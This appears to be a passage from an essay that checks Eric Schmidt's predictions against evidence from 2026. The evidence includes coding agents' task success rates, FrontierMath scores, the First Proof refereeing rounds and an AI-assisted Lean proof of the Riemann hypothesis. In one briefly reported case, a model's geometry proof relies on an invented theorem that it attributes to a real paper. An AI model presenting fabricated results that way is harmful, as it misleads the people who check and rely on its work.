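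A programmer's job also consists of many such tasks, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. If an agent has an independent 46 percent chance of completing each task, it will complete three in a row about one time in ten. In practice it could retry after a failure, so this only illustrates how an agent that scores well on single tasks can still fall far short of doing a whole job.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching a model's training for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Writing that kind of code is closer to what most programmers do.

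OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement. The success rate would have risen if researchers had learned to choose tasks that suited agents, and fallen if they had started assigning harder ones. Research at an AI company also differs from ordinary programming, and agents may do better on a routine business website than on a new experiment.

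Other measurements also suggest that people were still needed. In OpenAI's data up to the summer, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents rarely did high-level planning. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude also supplied some of the ratings used to produce the August figure.

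OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, which would still leave most of the team in place. In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output.

| Reading of "replaced" | At the deadline, 10 April 2026 | In autumn 2026 |
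|---|---|---|
| Most programmers lose their jobs | False: US developer employment had reached a record in February | Still no sign of it, though demand for engineers has stalled |
| AI writes most of the code | True at several leading companies, unproven for the industry | Still unproven for the industry |
| AI can do the whole job unaided | False: at OpenAI, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March | Still false: 46% in October |

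## Checking the claim about mathematicians

Schmidt's second prediction was that AI would match the top students in the best graduate mathematics programmes by 10 April 2026. This was a claim about ability, so employment figures can't settle it. Fortune (2026) reports that PhD admissions at top research universities fell by 15 percent in autumn 2026. But federal funding for mathematics research had also fallen by roughly 72 percent, so universities had a reason to cut places regardless of what AI could do.

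Schmidt gave a standard and a date but little else. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) treats claims about AI and mathematical research as a template with blanks for the tasks, fields, success rate, quality, cost and amount of human supervision. The comparison with doctoral students supplies the tasks. Doctoral students pass hard examinations and solve research problems that others pose, then later choose their own problems and write a thesis.

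### Examinations

The best-known early result came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), one of the company's general-purpose models scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for a gold medal and equivalent to complete solutions to five of the six problems. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95 percent on the US olympiad, where the best models had scored close to zero a year earlier. Enterprise DNA, a training company, relayed that result from the testing platform MathArena.

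Many top graduate students once did well in such contests, but a medal doesn't qualify anyone for a doctorate. FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, is closer to graduate work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level. The model must give a definite answer, such as a whole number or a formula, so that a computer can mark it.

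In April 2025, when Schmidt spoke, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20 percent of the questions in FrontierMath's first three tiers, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50 percent before the deadline, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Progress on Tier 4 was faster. The best models scored about 5 or 6 percent when Epoch launched it in July 2025; *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3 percent for o4-mini. GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31 percent (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38 percent, the best published result before the deadline.

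That figure may be too low. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. A model that answered a faulty problem correctly may have received no credit. Memorised answers probably don't explain the score. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for testing, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the other 20.

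A correct answer still isn't a proof. On one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. A good student would have used it too, but finding a preprint is a different skill from solving the problem. Epoch AI also gave the model a separate set of unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

Test scores are a better guide here than impressions. Weeks after Schmidt's speech, mathematicians met to write problems that o4-mini could not solve. One of them, Yang Hui He, told Scientific American that the model's work was what "a very, very good graduate student would be doing". If he was right, Schmidt's forecast came true almost at once, but in July the same model solved only three of the 48 Tier 4 problems.

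### Research problems before the deadline

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research that were closer to the work a supervisor gives a student. They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less but had kept the proofs off the internet. Many came from lemmas, the smaller results that support a larger theorem, and were not important enough to publish alone. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, presents the project as a response to years of publicity for olympiad scores, which had supported the "exaggerated predictions" of Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus.

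The mathematicians gave the best public models one attempt at many of the questions, and the models struggled. The mathematicians expected a longer exchange to produce better answers but chose not to try one. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

OpenAI did better with a model it had not released. The company judged that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct, after deciding that a sixth was wrong. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts. Doctoral students also get advice, but picking the best attempt takes someone who can recognise a good proof, so five out of ten overstates what the model could do alone.

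In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt gave a lower estimate of AI's level. He said the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or medium olympiad problem, which a strong school pupil or undergraduate might solve in a couple of hours. They may have remained unsolved only because few people had tried them.

### The second First Proof round

The mathematicians ran a stricter test seven weeks after the deadline, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help during the run. Thirty experts then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

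Between them, the systems gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five, at a total cost of $117. A program from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which mainly called the same model many times, passed six for $3,186. For one of the six, a problem about equations with random noise, the program proved the result in a new way, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

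Two other problems test Schmidt's standard more directly, because their contributors had described them as suitable for graduate students. One was in the theory of von Neumann algebras, and its contributor estimated that it would take a strong third- or fourth-year student two or three weeks. The other, about structures called matroids, was within reach of an advanced student in the field. No system passed on either problem, though the referees thought at least one attempt at each might be repairable with substantial work.

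These failures are strong evidence that public models were not yet reliable at this level, but the way the problems were chosen made the test harder than ordinary graduate work. The organisers wanted problems that needed an unusual idea, and several leading models had already failed to solve all ten in preliminary trials. The models would probably have passed more often on a random set of problems for doctoral students.

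### What Lean adds

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for a geometry problem relied on an invented theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. All three referees caught this. Finding such errors takes experts, and the organisers needed 30 of them to check 39 proofs.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can automate much of this checking. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program verifies that every step follows from definitions, stated assumptions and results already proved. A proof that relies on an invented theorem fails this check unless the author also proves that theorem or openly assumes it. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a Lean proof even if they don't trust the person or AI that wrote it.

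Experts must still confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. If a definition leaves out a case, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is readable or the result matters.

### From the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

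In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He had conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder. Professional mathematicians had worked on the question for decades, so Litt's comparison with olympiad problems no longer applied to the best AI results.

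Scores on Tier 4 also caught up. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version, according to henry's 2026 report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is 40 of the 41 private problems, but the score is not directly comparable with the earlier 38 percent because Epoch had changed the test in between. Epoch has since moved on to 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August, which AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean, as Burnham explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

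On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn preprints contained a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made publishable progress on roughly 9 percent of them, which would be a low rate for a student, though no student could attempt 4,000 problems.

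The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's model Claude in November, is much further beyond graduate level. It concerns the prime numbers, which are divisible only by one and themselves. There are 25 primes up to 100 and about 37.6 billion up to one trillion. A standard formula estimates these counts, and the hypothesis limits the estimate's error. At one trillion, the error can be at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003 percent of the count.

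Computers can confirm this limit for one number after another, but a proof has to cover all of the infinitely many numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute later offered $1 million for a proof. First Proof's problem about von Neumann algebras should have taken a strong student a few weeks, while mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

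Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

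MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His role resembled a supervisor's, while Claude wrote 17 million lines of verified proof.

### Whether AI met the standard in time

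AI had met Schmidt's standard on examinations by the deadline. It won contest medals and solved half of a set of problems that ranged up to advanced graduate level, in more fields than any one student studies.

Whether Schmidt's claim held for posed research problems depends on the comparison. A top student might have beaten OpenAI's unreleased model on a question in the student's own speciality, but almost certainly not on ten questions from many fields in one week. OpenAI wrote that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the February problems in that time. Schmidt spoke of "mathematicians" at the top of their programmes, who earn their reputation through depth in one field. Public models did not have that depth in April or in late May.

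AI clearly reached the standard on posed problems between May and October 2026, so this part of the forecast came true one to six months late. The delay could be shorter, because companies test models before they announce results. OpenAI may already have had a strong enough model on 10 April, but no published result from before the deadline shows that it did.

There is much less evidence that AI can choose worthwhile problems and develop them into a thesis. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), which appeared three days after the deadline, describes four mathematicians who gave Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve a new problem every day or two for months. The mathematicians chose the problems and learned how to word the prompts. In June Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures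 or useful definitions. People also chose the Riemann hypothesis and supplied OpenAI's 4,000 problems. The forecast was therefore partly met at the deadline, and even the proofs of late 2026 did not test whether AI can do this part of a student's work.

### The December 2025 remark

The Harvard Crimson reported Schmidt's remark at Harvard on 1 December 2025 about AI mathematicians arriving "in the next year". His original prediction had four months left to run, and a year from the Harvard remark would end almost eight months after that April deadline.

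He may not have meant to postpone anything. In April he had expected AI to match the best students first and leading professionals later, so he could have used "AI mathematicians" to mean AI at the professional level. He had also just said that computers were very close to discovering new facts, which suggests he meant AI more capable than a good student.

Still, he did not mention the earlier date, and his audience would have understood the prediction to have a full year to run. In effect he set a new deadline, whether or not he intended to. Alpöge announced his proof 11 days before that deadline, so the December remark turned out well. That doesn't make the April forecast correct, because it had its own deadline.
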